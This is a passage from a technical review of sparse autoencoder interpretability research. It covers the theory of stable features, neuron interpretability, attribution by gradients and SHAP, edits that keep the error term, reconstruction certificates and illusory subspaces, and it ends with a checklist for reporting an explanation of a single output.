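In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make the strongest case that stable features exist. They assume that a model builds each activation from at most K directions, drawn from a fixed list of M directions called atoms. They also assume that two different codes of this kind never produce the same activation, and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

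Under these assumptions, the atoms are provably unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary that fits every activation exactly can use fewer than K latents per activation, and any such dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K latents on some activation. For example, a dictionary could have a single entry for "tree beside a sidewalk". This saves space if trees and sidewalks always appear together, but describing a tree alone then takes that entry plus another to cancel the sidewalk.

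Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, and their reconstructions are only approximate. A second theorem covers this case. If atom i is active with probability pᵢ, an SAE with m latents recovers it whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × (total probability of all atoms beyond the m most common)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The SAE must use a suitable number of active latents, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. As the dictionary grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more of the common atoms and keeps the ones it already had.

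The theorem is consistent with the long-tailed experiment, in which the SAEs found mostly common features. It is also consistent with their failure when features were equally common, because those SAEs were far from the optimum that the theorem requires. They explained only 67% of the variance, though a dictionary of the right size could have reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. For a real model, nobody knows the lowest possible error, so researchers can't tell whether their SAE meets the theorem's condition.

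Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger ones. They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, and 26 to 59% of the directions matched between any two collections. The median was 1% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. The recurring directions are therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the collections.

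Large dictionaries also recovered general and specific concepts together, such as words starting with "a" and words starting with "ab". In one family of SAEs, the latent for "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew to a medium size, as researchers would expect from feature splitting, then improved as it grew further. This drop in accuracy disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents (L0) as the largest ones. Some feature splitting may therefore result from setting L0 too low.

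The findings of instability and recurrence are compatible. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. A large dictionary could have a stable core of common features and a long, unstable tail, in which case two runs would agree on only a minority of latents. The studies also set different standards for a match. Peng and colleagues accepted a cosine of 0.7, at which two directions share only about half of their squared length.

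The proved guarantee is also much weaker than the observed overlap. If an atom's probability falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the theorem guarantees grows as the square root of m, so it is on the order of 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. The evidence comes only from embedding models, and activations for single tokens in a language model may behave differently. Finally, recurrence doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Delisle and Tan found that adding an L1 penalty made latents more reproducible, but most of those latents still pointed partly along the massive direction.

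### Neurons that people can already read

Researchers began training dictionaries because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged part of that premise in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showing that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. They used this to trace a model's computations through its neurons without training a dictionary.

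*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the argument in November. The paper covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

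AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. A judge given the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This figure has the same weakness as most SAE scores, because the inactive passages were random text. Two other tests were more demanding. In the first, the researchers deleted a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In the second, text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

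Cammarata's companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. On this view, a neuron that seems to do unrelated jobs usually started with one job and expanded from it, as when a neuron for "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's strongly positive or strongly negative range) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary, come from an informal essay, and depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

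In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the methods for describing neurons have changed since then, so the rise can't all come from neurons becoming clearer. Better labelling would raise the scores of SAE latents too, so the early comparisons, which found latents more interpretable than neurons, are a poor guide to the current difference. To show that an SAE's latents are more interpretable than an MLP layer's own neurons, researchers would have to label both with the same agents and test both sets of labels on the same near misses.

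Neurons have clear advantages if they do as well as SAE features. They are part of the model, so they require no training, leave no error term and don't change from one SAE run to the next. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a concept spread across many neurons may still be easier to study as a single direction. The argument for neurons also applies only inside MLPs. In the residual stream, where researchers train many of their SAEs, individual coordinates have no special status, so researchers still have to learn a dictionary to get a sparse code.

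## Explaining a single output with the dictionary

Scores averaged over a dictionary don't tell a reader why a model gave one particular answer. To explain a single output, a researcher starts from one activation:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. Choose the quantity to explain, such as the logit of the model's answer (the score that the model converts into a probability).
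2. Compute the code, with the encoder or by solving for it, and subtract the reconstruction from the activation to get the error term.
3. Estimate how much each active latent and the error term contribute to the chosen quantity.
4. Attach labels to the latents that matter, preferably labels that have passed a test with near misses.
5. Edit the latents and check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

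Suppose a model completes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San" with "Francisco", and three latents are active at the last token. Each latent's contribution is its value times the effect of one unit of that latent on the logit of "Francisco".

| Part of the activation | Value | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for travel writing | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Latent for Spanish place names | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
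| Latent for the Golden Gate Bridge | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error term | | | 0.6 |

The most active latent, the one for travel writing, has the least effect on the "Francisco" logit. Ranking the latents by activation would therefore wrongly suggest that the model answered "Francisco" mainly because it was reading travel writing. The latent for Spanish place names lowers the logit, perhaps because it favours "Diego" and "Antonio".

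The contributions add up to 1.5, measured from a baseline activation equal to the decoder's fixed offset. The named latents supply 0.9 of this, and the error term supplies the other 0.6, or 40%. If we ignore the signs, the error term makes up only 17% (0.6 of 3.5), so a report should give the contributions themselves and not just a percentage. Explained variance can't replace this calculation because the model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Training a dictionary to preserve the model's outputs is one way to reduce the error term's share.

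### Gradients and their limits

The direct way to measure a latent's effect is to set it to zero and run the rest of the model again. With 65 active latents at each of 100 tokens, that would take 6,500 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients during training. Let h be the activation, e the error term and ∇m the gradient of the chosen quantity m with respect to h. The estimated contributions are

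latent i: zᵢ (dᵢ · ∇m)

error term: e · ∇m

Latents that are zero contribute nothing to this sum. *AtP* (2024), a study of attribution patching, notes that most of a dictionary's latents are zero on any given pass.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues applied the method to latents and error terms throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model. When they had two contrasting prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimated the effect of changing a latent from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. With a single prompt, they estimated the effect of changing it to zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends the use of zero by arguing that a latent is non-zero only when it makes part of the activation differ from its mean. This argument is weaker for a latent that fires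 on most tokens, because zero is an unusual value for it.

A gradient is the slope at the current activation, so the estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. Suppose the logit rises one for one with a latent until the latent reaches 1, then levels off. If the latent is at 4, the slope is zero and so is the estimate, but deleting the latent lowers the logit by 1. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope at several points between the reference and the actual value. With ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 3.6, three lie on the rising part, so the average slope is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Marks and colleagues found that the single gradient was accurate for most latents and error terms but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much better.

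### Latents that go along with an output

Researchers often use correlation rather than gradients to look for the latents behind a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this can fail. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. More generally, they prove that no statistic computed only from activations and outputs on natural prompts can determine the effect of moving the activation in a direction in which it never varies across those prompts. Gradients provide this information because they come from the model's own computation.

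In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Deleting the latent ranked first by a correlation-based method barely changed this probability. Deleting the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. A single backward pass predicted both results closely. The example was chosen after the overall results were known, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

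Wider tests covered four models and up to eleven tasks. When deleting a latent changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear probe fitted to the latent's activity. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token, while many latents fired earlier, and because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. A fairer test was to pick the latent with the largest steering effect from a list of candidates. The gradient picked it in 16 of 28 cases, the correlation-based method in three and the probe in one. These tests changed the activation by as much as the latent's highest observed value. For changes five times that size, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most latents.

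### SHAP on latents

SHAP is an attribution method based on Shapley values from game theory. It switches features from background values to their actual values in every possible order, and credits each feature with its average effect on the output. Suppose an output is z₁ × z₂, both latents are 1, and their background values are 0. SHAP gives each latent 0.5, which adds up to the output of 1. Gradient attribution gives each latent 1, which adds up to twice the output.

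Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on the latents of GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026). They trained classifiers to judge from the latents whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP and two gradient methods to attribute the classifiers' outputs to latents. They then edited the latents and measured how GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP's attributions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and did not reliably predict their direction.

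SHAP may still have described the classifier correctly, because the classifier could rely on latents that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between the two words. The failure may come from explaining the classifier but testing GPT-2. Guo and colleagues computed their gradients through the language model itself, which may be why their predictions did much better. Either way, agreement among attribution methods is poor evidence that an explanation of the model is correct.

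The study also found that including inactive latents can distort the scoring of such explanations. Across all latents, SHAP values for a single review predicted which latents mattered in that review far better than values averaged over many reviews, with correlations of 0.35 and −0.22. Much of the difference came from latents that were inactive in the review, whose deletion has no effect. Among active latents, the averaged values did better, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08 for the single-review values. This second comparison is the relevant one because an explanation of one output consists of active latents.

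When Xie and Al-Moubayed added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the latents that had changed with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the AUROC was only 0.52, even though GPT-2's preference moved as expected in 77% of those cases. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many latents, none of which stands out.

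### Edits that keep the error term

Attributions are predictions, and edits test them. An edit should change only the latents in question. To derive one, write the activation as its reconstruction plus the error term, then replace the code z with an edited code z′ and leave the rest alone:

h = b + Dz + e

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, the model runs exactly as before. A common alternative replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′. This also removes the error term, so the measured effect combines two changes. In the bridge example, deleting the travel latent lowers the logit by 0.4 if the error term is kept and by 1.0 if it is removed. Deleting the latent for Spanish place names should raise the logit by 1.0, but the measured rise is only 0.4 if the error term is also removed.

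Xie and Al-Moubayed dealt with this by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. The subtraction is exact if the rest of the model is linear. In a real model, the later layers receive an inexact reconstruction of the activation, and they may respond to the edit differently than if it had been made to the original activation.

Keeping the error term doesn't guarantee that the model could produce the edited activation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that requires attributions to predict the effects of interventions of a kind the model learned to handle in training. Ordinary language models aren't trained with latents deleted, so strictly speaking most SAE edits don't qualify. An edit comes closer if it replaces the latent's value with its value on a similar prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend comparing each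 edit with one of equal length in a random direction, and checking outputs that shouldn't change.

Edits can also show how much of a behaviour the named latents account for. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verb forms such as "do" and "does". They set every latent and error term outside their explanation to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms could account for most of it. But removing all the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. For sentences with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like", they kept the explanation small enough for people to label every part. This explanation had 86 parts and recovered only 21% of the performance.

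A partial account can still be useful. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses that had learned to rely on gender. A person read the labels of the most influential latents and deleted the latents related to gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, so the labels were good enough for a person to predict the edit's effect.

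### Small changes that alter the list

If an explanation describes how a model understands "shovel", most of it should still apply to "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026) by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and comparing the latents active on the noun before and after. Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's original latents stopped activating, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

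An inactive latent doesn't mean the model has lost the information. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents were detectable at an earlier layer. Of these, around 80% had raw values on the noun close to the firing threshold, not strongly negative ones. Absorption could explain some losses, but Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce it, showed much the same pattern. The model may also represent a noun differently after an adjective, in which case the code should change. The experiment can't distinguish this change from instability in the SAE.

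*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports a related problem in explanations that trace latents from one layer to the next. An attribution graph uses gradients to predict how a change in one latent affects latents in the next layer, assuming that the same latents stay active. In a TopK SAE, a small change can break this assumption. If k is 2 and the three highest raw values are 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50, raising the third by 0.02 switches off the second latent and switches on the third at 0.52. In five pairs of public SAEs, deleting one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases.

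Li corrected the graph by adding the predicted changes to all the raw values and selecting the top k again. For one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted code from 0.74 to 0.12, where predicting no change scores 1. But the corrected codes were worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb would change. When latents switch on and off, the reconstruction changes more than the real activation does, and the error term absorbs the difference. Some of the change in which latents are active therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule and has little to do with the model's computation.

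### Certifying a reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a mathematical guarantee in June 2026 that a dictionary preserves enough of a model's predictions. They run the model on SAE reconstructions, using only latents from a pool collected on earlier text. Apart from allowances for sampling error, their bound is

model's loss ≤ loss with the SAE + reconstruction gap + Δ × mismatch rate

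The reconstruction gap is the average difference in loss that the SAE causes on each text. The mismatch rate is how often a new input needs a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The SAE counts as certified if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. For Llama 3 8B, uniform guessing gives a loss of 16.97 bits per token, and Δ is about the same.

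| Layer | Loss with the SAE | Reconstruction gap | Mismatch rate | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.009 | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.052 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.020 | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 7.17 |

Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 fail however much test data the researchers use, while layers 20 and above can pass. But layer 16 fails only narrowly. Its bound would be about 16.17 bits without the mismatch term, so a larger pool of latents might be enough to certify it. The early layers may look worse than they should because the procedure keeps a fixed number of latents regardless of the rule used to train the SAE. On GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

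A reconstruction can pass this check and still change many predictions. At layer 30, it changed the model's most likely next token in a third of cases. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their guarantee covers only predictions, not the meaning or causal role of any latent. It also describes an average over many texts, and a single prompt can be much better or worse. In one of their examples, the model had to deduce that a violinist called Mira is not completely "silent" on stage. With the layer 12 reconstruction, it predicted an exclamation mark, but with the layer 24 reconstruction, it gave the right answer with almost unchanged probabilities. Anyone explaining a single output can run the check on that prompt, which takes one extra pass through the later layers.

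### Success through a dormant pathway

Even an edit that keeps the error term and changes the output as predicted can support a false explanation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, later published in 2024, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal coordinates:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

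The third coordinate varies with the input and affects the output. The first also varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the ignored coordinate with the dormant one. If we run the network on x = 1 and replace the activation's component along this direction with its value for an input of 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, but the third coordinate, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed. The component varies with the input because of the first coordinate, while editing it changes the output through the second. A latent with this direction could therefore have an accurate label and pass the editing test, yet play no part in the network's normal computation.

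They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using prompts that name two people, such as Mary and John, and end just before the name of the person John gives something to. The model correctly completes such a prompt with "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names. Replacing the activation's component along this direction with the component from a prompt with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the layer's whole activation raised that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in the same test, which suggests that the model uses it.

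This interpretation is disputed. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates of the toy network makes the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one, but they argue that a real model's separate components don't allow such a rotation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take an approach that doesn't depend on calling a pathway dormant. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. On this approximation, the rest of the MLP activation in the GPT-2 example must have had an opposite effect of about 55 percentage points.

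They also found that training a direction to have a large effect tends to produce this excess. In one small model, a trained direction changed the output three times as much as swapping the entire final activation. Across the models they studied, most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the network's own effect. Standard SAE training doesn't train latents to affect the output, so they are less likely to have this problem. It can still arise if a researcher searches thousands of latents for the one with the largest effect. A useful check is to swap the whole activation at the same place, because a latent with a larger effect than that swap needs further explanation.

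### Used latents that seem idle

The reverse error is to dismiss a latent that the model does use. Suppose two latents are both at 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. The gradient is zero for both latents, and integrated gradients computed for one latent at a time are also zero. SHAP has an advantage in this case because it averages over different orders of adding the latents. With a background of zero, it would give each latent 0.5.

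Real models can also compensate for a deletion during the test. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another. A deletion with no effect therefore shows only that the model can produce the same output without the latent under those conditions.

Researchers can check for redundancy by deleting related latents together. Testing every pair among 65 active latents would take 2,080 runs, so it makes sense to start with latents that have similar labels or directions. Researchers can also turn on an inactive latent. In the capped example, raising either latent from 0 to 1 when both are off raises the output to 1, although deleting only one when both are on doesn't change the output.

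### Reporting one explanation

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a latent's role in a mechanism. Stronger evidence includes contrasting prompts, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways. For one output, a careful report should state:

- the prompt, model, layer, token and quantity explained, and the reference from which it measures contributions
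- the dictionary, how the researcher computed the code, and which latents were close to the firing threshold
- the signed contribution of each named latent, of all the other latents together, and of the error term
- how well each label predicted the latent's activity on near misses
- the predicted and measured effect of each edit with the error term kept, alongside a random edit of the same length
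- the effect of swapping the whole activation, and of deleting related latents together
- whether the account held when the researcher reworded the prompt
- how many latents, layers and prompts the researcher tried before choosing this example

In the bridge example, the bridge latent contributes an estimated 1.5 to the logit and the error term an estimated 0.6. Neither estimate has been checked with an editing test. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the model answered "Francisco" because it recognised the bridge.
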